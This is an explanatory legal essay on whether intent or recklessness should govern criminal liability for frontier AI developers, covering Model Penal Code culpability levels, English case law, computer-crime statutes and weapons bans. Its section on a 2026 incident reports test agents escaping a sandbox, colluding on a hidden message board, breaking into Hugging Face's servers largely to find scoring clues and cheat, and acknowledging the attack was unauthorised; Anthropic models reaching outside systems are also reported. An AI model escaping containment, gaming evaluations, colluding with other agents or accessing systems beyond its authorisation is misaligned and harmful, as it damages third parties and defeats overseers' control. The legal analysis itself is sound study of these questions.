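# Intent versus recklessness as legal standards for dangerous AI development

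## The states of mind that criminal law distinguishes

Intent and recklessness are two of the mental states that criminal law distinguishes. Someone acts with intent when they consciously aim to do something forbidden or cause a harmful result. Someone acts recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it without a good enough reason. For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove a mental state of this kind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, as well as the wrongful act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability and generative AI, starts from the same two requirements. Legislators are now trying to apply these old categories to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

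The fit is awkward because of what people at these companies say. Several of the companies are openly working towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across most tasks (each bill on the subject defines it differently). In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also described continual new releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. The State of AI, a news site, quoted him as adding that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

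Nobody at the frontier AI labs says they want a catastrophe. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first laboratory, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX after him. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quoted a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", which is an accusation of recklessness. Whether these developers are reckless, deliberate wrongdoers, or neither depends on how the law defines those categories and on what exactly the developers intend.

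### Four levels, and one with no mental state at all

Older American law used the terms "general intent" and "specific intent", which lawyers have long criticised as vague and confusing (*Default Culpability Requirements*, 2020). The standard replacement is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four levels of mental state. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (Scott England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions on mental states show the Code's influence. English law has no such code, and its nearest equivalents come mostly from judges. The table's English column is drawn from the law of homicide, as summarised in *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) by the Law Commission, the independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales.

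| Level | Model Penal Code, for a result such as a death | Nearest English counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause it | Direct intention: the person acts in order to bring it about |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Oblique intention: the person foresees it as virtually certain, and a jury may treat that as intention |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Recklessness: the person is aware of the risk and unreasonably runs it |
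| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Negligence; for manslaughter it must be "gross", so bad that a jury judges it criminal |
| Strict liability | No mental state needed | No mental state needed |

A reckless person is aware of the risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. For both, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

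Under section 2.02(5) of the Model Penal Code, proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a lower one. An offence of recklessly causing a disaster therefore also covers someone who caused it on purpose, while an offence of intentionally causing one does not cover someone who was only reckless. A legislature choosing between intent and recklessness for AI developers is setting the minimum level of culpability needed for conviction.

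The word "intentionally" has a narrower meaning in the American Model Penal Code than in English law. The Code equates it with "purposely", so a person who merely knows that a result will follow does not intend it under the Code, although an English jury might find that they did.

### Foreseeing what one does not want

Oblique intent extends "intention" beyond aim or purpose. The standard illustration is a man who plants a bomb on an aircraft to destroy his cargo and claim the insurance. He would be glad if the crew survived, but he knows that they won't. The Law Commission's 2005 consultation paper *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* calls this the classic case for extending the term.

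English judges took decades to settle how nearly certain a foreseen result must be before a jury can find intention. In 1975, in a case about a woman who burned down her rival's house and killed the children inside, three of the five Law Lords upheld the murder conviction but gave three different tests. One required foresight that death or serious injury was highly probable, another required only that it was probable, and the third would have accepted foresight of "a serious risk". Later cases tightened the test, and the House of Lords in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) fixed the threshold at virtual certainty. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there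 was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn reasoned that the phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

That correction matters a great deal for AI developers. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is alarming, and on the loosest of the 1975 tests a prosecutor could have argued that anyone who believed it and built the system anyway intended the resulting deaths. Since *Woollin* that argument fails, because a 10% chance is far from virtual certainty.

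A jury need not find intent even when a death was virtually certain. The House of Lords changed the model direction to say that a jury may "find" intention rather than "infer" it, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been wrong to tell jurors that they must find it. The Law Commission records an objection from two criminal-law scholars, Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, that juries have no guidance on when they may accept that a death was virtually certain and still decline to call it intended.

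Uncertainty about whether a plan will work complicates the test for intent, and this matters more for AI than it did for aircraft. Suppose a man bombs an aircraft for some purpose other than killing the crew, using a bomb that fails half the time. He can't be certain that the crew will die, yet almost everyone would say that he intended to kill them. The Law Commission dealt with this by asking what the defendant foresaw would happen if he succeeded in his purpose. The bomber knows that if the bomb works, the crew will die. By contrast, a father trapped in the attic of a burning house might throw his daughter to the crowd below because she will otherwise burn. He may be almost sure that the fall will badly injure her, but he is trying to avoid injury, and she will be unhurt if his plan succeeds, so under this test he does not intend to injure her.

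For a developer, the useful question is whether the harm would come from the project's success or from its failure. Most developers think of success as a powerful system that does as it is told, and of catastrophe as the result of getting it wrong. That puts them nearer to the father than to the bomber, at least on intent, although the father had a far better excuse. Some critics believe that any superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which would make catastrophe part of success. A developer who privately agreed and carried on would be in the bomber's position, even if he thought he would probably fail to build it. His intent would depend on what he himself believed, however well founded the critics' certainty might be.

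German law defines intent more broadly. Its third grade of intent, *dolus eventualis*, covers a person who foresees a result as possible and accepts that his conduct may bring it about, even if the result is unwelcome. The Law Commission gives the example of two robbers who strangled a man with a leather belt to stop him fighting back, realising that he might die. A developer who foresees disaster as possible already meets the first of the two conditions. A German court would then have to decide whether he had accepted that possibility or had seriously relied on preventing the disaster.

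### Intended what?

In criminal law, a mental state such as intent always attaches to an element, one of the facts that make up the offence. The *Model Penal Code* sorts elements into conduct, the circumstances around it and its results, and each may require its own mental state. When a statute names one mental state without specifying which elements it governs, section 2.02(4) applies it to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears.

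A developer might intend at least three different things. It might intend to do the research, meaning conduct such as hiring people, buying chips and starting a training run. It might intend to produce a system with a given capability, such as superintelligence or the ability to break into computers unaided. Or it might intend the harm that such a system could do. The managers of a frontier developer intend the research. If they have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, they intend that too, even if they put their chance of success at one in twenty. A problem in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, a companion to a criminal-law textbook, illustrates this reasoning. Peter smears peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush in the hope that she is allergic to it. She is, and she dies. Peter intended to kill her because he was trying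 to, even though he thought the plan was unlikely to work.

An AI developer's managers want the capability, as an end or as a means to revenue, cures or prestige, and they don't need to harm anyone to get any of these. If the system worked and hurt nobody, they would not consider the project a failure. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it intends to build the most dangerous technology in history without intending any harm.

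Under section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition negates the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A lab's promise to build superintelligence only once it can show that the system is safe might fall within that exception if the statute is meant to prevent catastrophe, but not if it is meant to prevent anyone from having such a system at all.

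### One training run, five states of mind

An invented case makes the levels easier to compare. A lab spends ninety days training a model to find software flaws and exploit them by itself, and hopes to sell it to security firms. A UK bill treats that skill as a sign that a system is approaching superintelligence. The training works, but during an internal test the model gets out onto the internet and shuts down the computers of several hospitals, and nine patients die. In the versions that follow, only what the managers want and know changes.

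Suppose first that the managers have taken money from someone who wants those patients dead, and that the test is a cover. In that case, they cause the deaths purposely.

In a version of this example without the money, the managers want only a product, but every earlier version of the system has broken out within hours and attacked hospital systems. Their engineers warn that this one will do the same and that people will die. The managers believe them and regret it, but start the test because a contract is due on Friday. Under the Code, they kill knowingly, and an English jury may find that they intended the deaths.

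In a case with a weaker warning, the engineers put the chance of a fatal escape at one in ten. The managers read the memo, accept the figure and go ahead to beat a competitor. They are reckless if the risk was unjustifiable, and a defence lawyer would spend most of the trial arguing that it was justified.

In a fourth version, there is no memo. The test machine has a live internet connection that any careful lab would have checked for, but the managers never consider the possibility. They are negligent, perhaps grossly.

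In the last case, the managers seal the test environment, bring in outside evaluators and act on every recommendation, but the model escapes through a hardware fault that no one in the industry knew about. They can be guilty only of a strict liability offence.

In all five versions the managers intended to run the training and to produce a model that could hack on its own. An offence of intentionally causing death would cover the first group and, in England, probably the second. An offence of intentionally building a model that can hack on its own would cover all five groups, including the careful managers in the last version. How broadly a bill that "requires intent" applies therefore depends mostly on what a person must intend to be guilty.

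### When the statute is silent

Legislatures often write criminal statutes that specify no mental state, but courts usually still require one to avoid convicting blameless people. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically. Federal law made possessing an unregistered machine gun a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but the statute did not specify what the owner had to know. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun, partly because many people own guns innocently and partly because the penalty was heavy. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a jury had convicted a man of making threats on Facebook after being told that it was enough if a reasonable person would have read his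 posts as threats. The Court reversed the conviction because that instruction required only negligence, and it left open whether recklessness would be enough.

Both decisions draw on an older one, *Morissette v. United States*, in which the Court refused to treat theft of government property as a strict-liability crime. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal intent, that the Court treated criminal intent as a foundational principle while accepting that juries ordinarily infer it from circumstances. English courts similarly presume that a crime requires a guilty mind. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords cleared a landlady whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge.

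The *Model Penal Code* turns the presumption into a default rule. If the definition of an offence does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The Code allows strict liability only for minor "violations" and for offences under other statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire has enacted much the same scheme. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, murder, felonies and misdemeanours all require one of the four mental states, and only a violation can be committed without one.

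A model's dangerous capability, like the automatic fire of the rifle in *Staples*, is a hidden feature of something the defendant admits to having. If Congress banned the training of models with a listed capability but didn't specify a mental state, a court might well require proof that the developer knew of the capability. That could be hard to show because models behave in ways that surprise their own makers, and Just Security argues that this unpredictability may shield developers wherever the law requires that they acted knowingly. Prosecutors could reply that the Court in *Staples* contrasted rifles with hand grenades, whose owners can hardly be surprised that the law regulates them. A company that has warned its shareholders of existential risk would have trouble arguing that its product is more like a rifle than a grenade.

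### Why intent usually ranks higher

Intent is usually graded above recklessness because it is considered more blameworthy. A person who aims to kill will adjust the plan if the victim seems likely to survive, whereas a reckless person would generally be relieved if nothing happened. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) ranks intention as the most culpable, followed by recklessness and then negligence. The Commission also argues that separate crimes should reflect this order, so that the name of each offence fairly describes what the offender did and the most culpable offenders receive the heaviest sentences. Its provisional scheme would reserve first-degree murder for people who intended to kill. According to Rozenberg's outline of the proposals in *Murder, she wrote*, reckless killing would remain manslaughter, the lowest of three tiers.

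The ranking is open to challenge, and the Law Commission itself once leaned the other way. In 2005 it thought it wrong that someone who saw death as highly probable should escape a murder conviction merely because he did not think it virtually certain. It proposed that killing with a "couldn't care less" attitude should count as second-degree murder. One of its examples was a business that, to save money, knowingly installs dangerously faulty boilers, which later explode and kill the people in the house. The Commission accepted that such a person attacks no one, so it kept the case out of first-degree murder, but it still thought "manslaughter" too mild a word for the worst examples.

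A frontier developer that ran a known and unjustified risk of mass death would resemble the boiler installer far more than the man with the bomb, but the installer endangers only a few households. Under the Commission's 2026 scheme, the seriousness of a crime depends on both culpability and the harm done, and a judge could still impose a life sentence for manslaughter. When the harm is equal, intent ranks as worse than recklessness. That ranking is much less useful for comparing a man who means to kill one person with a board of directors that knowingly takes a one-in-ten risk of killing several billion.

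## Computer-crime law and the AI agents that broke into other companies

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Nobody died, but the facts were otherwise close to the invented hospital case, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

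### The break-in, and what staff had seen beforehand

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a group of isolated virtual computers with no open route to the internet. It had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see everything the models could do. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype. The company had trained it for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release it.

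Agents found a way out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face's own analysis found that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Most of the agents were looking for clues to how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

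OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their logged reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and that they joined largely to help the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent describing the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

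If an employee had written that in an email while breaking in, a prosecutor would have most of the evidence needed for a case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the same point at a Senate hearing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his suggestion that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports would produce something like an indictment, including a confession.

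But no employee gave the order, so any case against the company's staff depends on what they chose and what they knew. They chose to run the test with reduced safeguards. What they knew built up over two months, and nearly all the public evidence of it comes from OpenAI's own chronology:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents going online against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what the board was |
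| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

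The next day agents were back on the internet, and they later escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later, and the company disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

Other companies then reviewed their own tests. Anthropic reread its transcripts and found that its Claude models had got into the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that the company blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company,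 and Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties", and that its agents had targeted an Australian government website that held health information.

### Three tiers of damage

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Paragraph (a)(5), which covers damage to computers, has three tiers that differ mainly in the mental state a prosecutor must prove about the damage.

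| Tier | What the defendant must do | Mental state for the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent | Ten years |
| (B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | Five years |
| (C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss | One year |

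The longer sentences for the first two tiers require further harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. "Loss" includes what a victim spends on investigating and repairing the damage. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file doesn't obviously impair it, so the theft of Hugging Face's code might not count as damage, but the agents also altered a private repository and parts of the company's computing infrastructure.

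The published facts do not satisfy tier (A). OpenAI's staff started software that sends commands, but they did not know that any of those commands would reach Hugging Face, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone wanted to damage it.

Tier (B), the one Cohen and colleagues pick out, looks much more promising. In this tier "recklessly" applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must first show that the defendant *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, disabled safeguards on purpose and left the model a restricted connection to the outside world. That is a respectable argument about the damage, but it doesn't show intentional unauthorised access. OpenAI's staff intended their agents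 to use OpenAI's own test machines, which they had every right to do, and the sandbox was there to keep the agents out of anyone else's.

So recklessness about the break-in itself is not enough. Suppose a manager believed a memo's estimate that the chance of a break-in was one in three, and started the test anyway. He would have been reckless about the break-in, perhaps outrageously so, but tier (B) would not cover him unless a court stretched "intentionally" well beyond its ordinary meaning.

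Tier (C) is harsher as written, since someone who breaks in is guilty of any damage that follows, however careful they were. But it has the same first condition, intentional access, so OpenAI's staff fall outside it for the same reason. The Act's separate offence of obtaining information from a computer, in paragraph (a)(2), would fit the theft of the code better than any of the damage tiers, but it also requires intentional access.

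Justice Department policy also requires proof of knowledge. Johnson's article on the legal questions quotes a rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

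A prosecutor's best way around this would be to treat the agents' entry as the company's own. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a person, not an AI tool, does the "accessing" under the Act, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported. That leaves open which person does. A later section discusses whether an intention that only the agent had can be attributed to the company.

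### The student whose program got away

Courts have dealt with an experiment that got out of control before. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to show how weak its security was. He meant it to spread quietly and built in a check to limit how often it copied itself onto any one machine, but he misjudged the rate, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was too clogged for the message to get through in time.

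The Act then made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the losses as well as the access, and he had plainly not intended the losses. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the argument and upheld his conviction. An earlier version of the Act had repeated the mental state before the part about harm, but the 1986 version did not. Congress had also chosen the word "intentionally" to protect people who stumble into other people's files by mistake, a concern about access rather than damage. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s default rule, "intentionally" would normally have applied to the losses too, and Morris might have won. He received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. Congress later split the offence into tiers.

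Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as support for charging a company whose AI gets loose, because the program did its damage without further direction from its author. The case helps a prosecutor on the question of damage but helps the defence on access, because Morris wrote his program to enter computers on which he had no account. Only the scale of the harm surprised him, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted neither the entry nor the harm. The alert's other precedent, a civil suit over a remote software update that Porsche sent to its customers' cars, has the same limit, because Porsche sent the update on purpose even though the damage was an accident.

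### The same gap in British law

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows that their act in relation to the computer is unauthorised. They must either intend to impair the computer's operation or be reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, applies when an unauthorised act causes serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or creates a significant risk of such damage. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of health services, so the section would cover an attack that shut down hospitals. Recklessness about the damage is again enough. The maximum sentence is fourteen years, or life for the worst cases, including those in which the act kills people or creates a significant risk of doing so.

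Sections 3 and 3ZA both treat causing an act as doing it, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a manager typed the commands. The manager must still have known that the act was unauthorised. That is a slightly lower bar than the American one, since a person can know about an intrusion without wanting it. If a manager watched agents move through a stranger's servers and let the run continue because the data were interesting, he would have the knowledge of the intrusion that both sections require. An American prosecutor would have to argue that by letting the run continue he had *intentionally* accessed those servers. By OpenAI's account, nobody was watching in that way in July, because its staff did not link their agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it began.

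### Reckless testing, or a crash test that went wrong

Opinion is divided on whether OpenAI was reckless in the ordinary sense, which is a separate question from whether the Act covers it. In the Los Angeles Times article, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said in the same article that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

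The argument for OpenAI is that its test was like a crash test, in which a carmaker deliberately crashes cars on a closed track to learn what happens before the public drives them. OpenAI needed to know how well its models could hack before it could decide what safeguards to put on them, and it could not learn this from a model that refuses to hack. It ran the test in a sandbox. On this view, reducing the safeguards was part of responsible testing, and the failure was one of engineering. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, took a related view of intent in the same article, calling it "a pretty big stretch" to say that these companies were trying to hack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

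Recklessness does not require malice, and the crash-test comparison has a weakness because it depends on the carmaker's track being closed. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a shared internal service in June, and the company resumed the tests two days after finding out about the takeover. Measuring a model's full ability requires letting it attempt the hacking, but it is less clear that it requires leaving out the systems that review what the model is doing. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

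The nature of the test made trouble even more likely. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the company acknowledged that some tasks might have no known solution. It gave these 198 tasks to a model it had trained not to give up. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Earlier, on 8 May, an agent whose task was impossible without internet access had tried to break out and failed.

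This is strong evidence that someone at OpenAI should have seen a break-out coming. But recklessness requires actual awareness, and OpenAI has real arguments that it lacked it. The people who noticed the message board in May were not the people who handled the incident in July. The July responders treated what they found as a security breach, fixed it and told the supplier about the flaw before testing resumed. An escape through a different, unknown flaw is weaker evidence of awareness than an escape through one they had left unfixed. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, which is closer to admitting carelessness than awareness.

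Wijk and colleagues provide only a limited outside check on that account. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen, and their remit excluded the incidents during training and the company's handling of events. Internal messages that the public has not seen probably show what staff thought when they let the June run continue or restarted testing on 7 July.

Anthropic's position looks different. Its staff appear to have believed that the test machines were offline, and that mistake would be at worst negligent unless someone had reason to doubt it and went ahead. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argued in Johnson's article that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that any repetition would be at least "knowing". This argument is stronger for tests that began after July than for intrusions that had already happened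 by then, and Anthropic found its own intrusions by going back through its records. Even for later tests, knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular run will, and the Act does not punish recklessness about access.

### Investigations, lawsuits and a bill

Hugging Face went to the FBI before anyone knew that the intruder belonged to OpenAI. On 2 June, five weeks before the break-out, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues read the order as adding to the danger for companies that test with reduced safeguards. *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a summary from another firm, Baker McKenzie, describes the order's targets as "bad actors" who use agents for nefarious purposes, a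 description that seems to fit OpenAI much less well.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, favoured the narrower reading when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him at a hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times article, he said the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act" and should not punish those who build something lawful that a criminal then alters. A lawful model that breaks into another company during its developer's test fits neither description. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said only that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. No prosecutor had brought charges by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

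The states have gone further, in the civil courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI subpoenas and then sued it in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The suit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The allegation of knowledge goes beyond negligence. It also makes the subpoenas important, because proof of what staff knew would have to come from the company's files.

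Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and has asked for a temporary injunction. According to Dickinson Wright's article, the state calls ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" and has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has brought a private suit under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that suit, citing its technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back. Baker McKenzie notes that a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. However, a claim that depends on knowledge or intent still requires a person who had that knowledge or intent.

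In Congress, Hawley opened an investigation in September, and on 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill has separate rules for the people who run agents and the people who build them. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The operator would no longer need to intend the break-in, which closes the gap in tier (B). But the phrase seems to attach the recklessness to the agent, so a court would have to decide whether it means the operator's state of mind or some standard for the software's behaviour.

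Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence. Murphy has said that the heads of big AI companies would face prison. When Hawley previewed the bill, he seemed to describe a standard that would be harder to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he spoke of agents that companies design "in a reckless fashion" and of charging companies that *know* what their agents can do. The developer's offence resembles the failure-to-prevent offences covered in a later section.

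Under either version, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was running the test to measure how well they could do it. The deciding question in a trial over the Hugging Face break-in would be whether the sandbox, with the repairs staff made on 5 and 6 July, was a reasonable safeguard.

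## Weapons bans as a model for an offence of intent

Weapons law applies much earlier than computer-crime law, which applies only once someone has got into a computer without permission. In both the United States and Britain, a person who grows a pathogen to use as a weapon can go to prison for life, even if they never release it. That makes weapons law an obvious model for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and compared their proposed prison terms with those for building nuclear weapons.

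Weapons bans are hard to use as a model for AI because most weapons offences depend on what the dangerous material is for, and AI developers say their systems are for medicine, science and office work.

### What the material is for

The basic rule comes from two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member states from ever developing, producing or keeping germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 classes every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and police riot control.

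Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A simple list of banned substances would have banned useful chemicals such as chlorine and phosgene, which armies used to kill soldiers in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics. It would also have missed any poison invented after the treaty was signed. The chemical treaty does have lists, but they determine what states must declare and inspectors must check, and a chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any of them.

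The test considers type and quantity, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the holder claims. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. A clinic with a few vials is plainly within the law, while a man with a jar of the same toxin in his garage would struggle to justify having it. The law can even treat two portions of one batch differently. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a flask that an army laboratory lawfully kept for testing vaccines.

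The biological treaty also bans weapons and equipment "designed" to spread germs for hostile purposes, and that part has no exception for peaceful ones. In the late 1990s the CIA had contractors build and test a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered the work defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that the device was still a germ bomb, regardless of who built it or why. OpenAI made a similar argument to the officials' when it defended its hacking tests by saying it had to see the dangerous capability to guard against it.

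### The statutes and their mental states

Treaties bind governments, so each country has to pass its own laws to punish individuals. The main American and British offences differ a good deal in what a prosecutor must prove.

| Statute | Conduct | Mental state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 175(a) | Developing, producing or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge, plus the forbidden purpose | Up to life |
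| 18 U.S.C. § 175(b) | Possessing one of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge of the possession | Up to 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 229 | Developing, producing, possessing or using a chemical weapon | Knowledge; the intended purpose is part of the definition of the weapon | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Biological Weapons Act 1974, section 1 (UK) | Developing, producing or keeping an agent or toxin with no peaceful justification | None stated | Up to life |
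| Chemical Weapons Act 1996, section 2 (UK) | Developing, producing, possessing or using a chemical weapon | An intention that the object will have only permitted uses takes it outside the ban | Up to life |
| 42 U.S.C. § 2122, with penalties in § 2272(b) | Taking part in the development of an atomic weapon, or making or possessing one | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. § 832(a) | Taking part in a foreign terrorist power's programme to build weapons of mass destruction, or supporting it | Wilfulness for taking part, knowledge for material support | Up to 20 years |

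Section 175(a) is the closest to a pure offence of intent, but the purpose it forbids is broad. Under section 175(c), "for use as a weapon" includes having the material for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes, so a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant had chosen a target. A plan of attack may also matter little under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act. In 2015 Mohammed Ali, a programmer from Liverpool, tried to buy ricin from an FBI agent posing as a dark web seller. He told the jury that he was merely curious, but he was convicted and sentenced to eight years in prison.

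Congress added section 175(b) in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant lacked a peaceful justification for what he had, rather than that he meant to use it as a weapon. The Supreme Court has since made it harder to read such a standard as covering a scientist who was merely careless. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors had prescribed opioids outside proper medical practice, under a statute that punished knowingly distributing drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that the prosecution had to prove that they knew, or intended, that their prescriptions were unauthorised. A court that followed this reasoning might well require proof that a scientist knew his stock had no peaceful justification.

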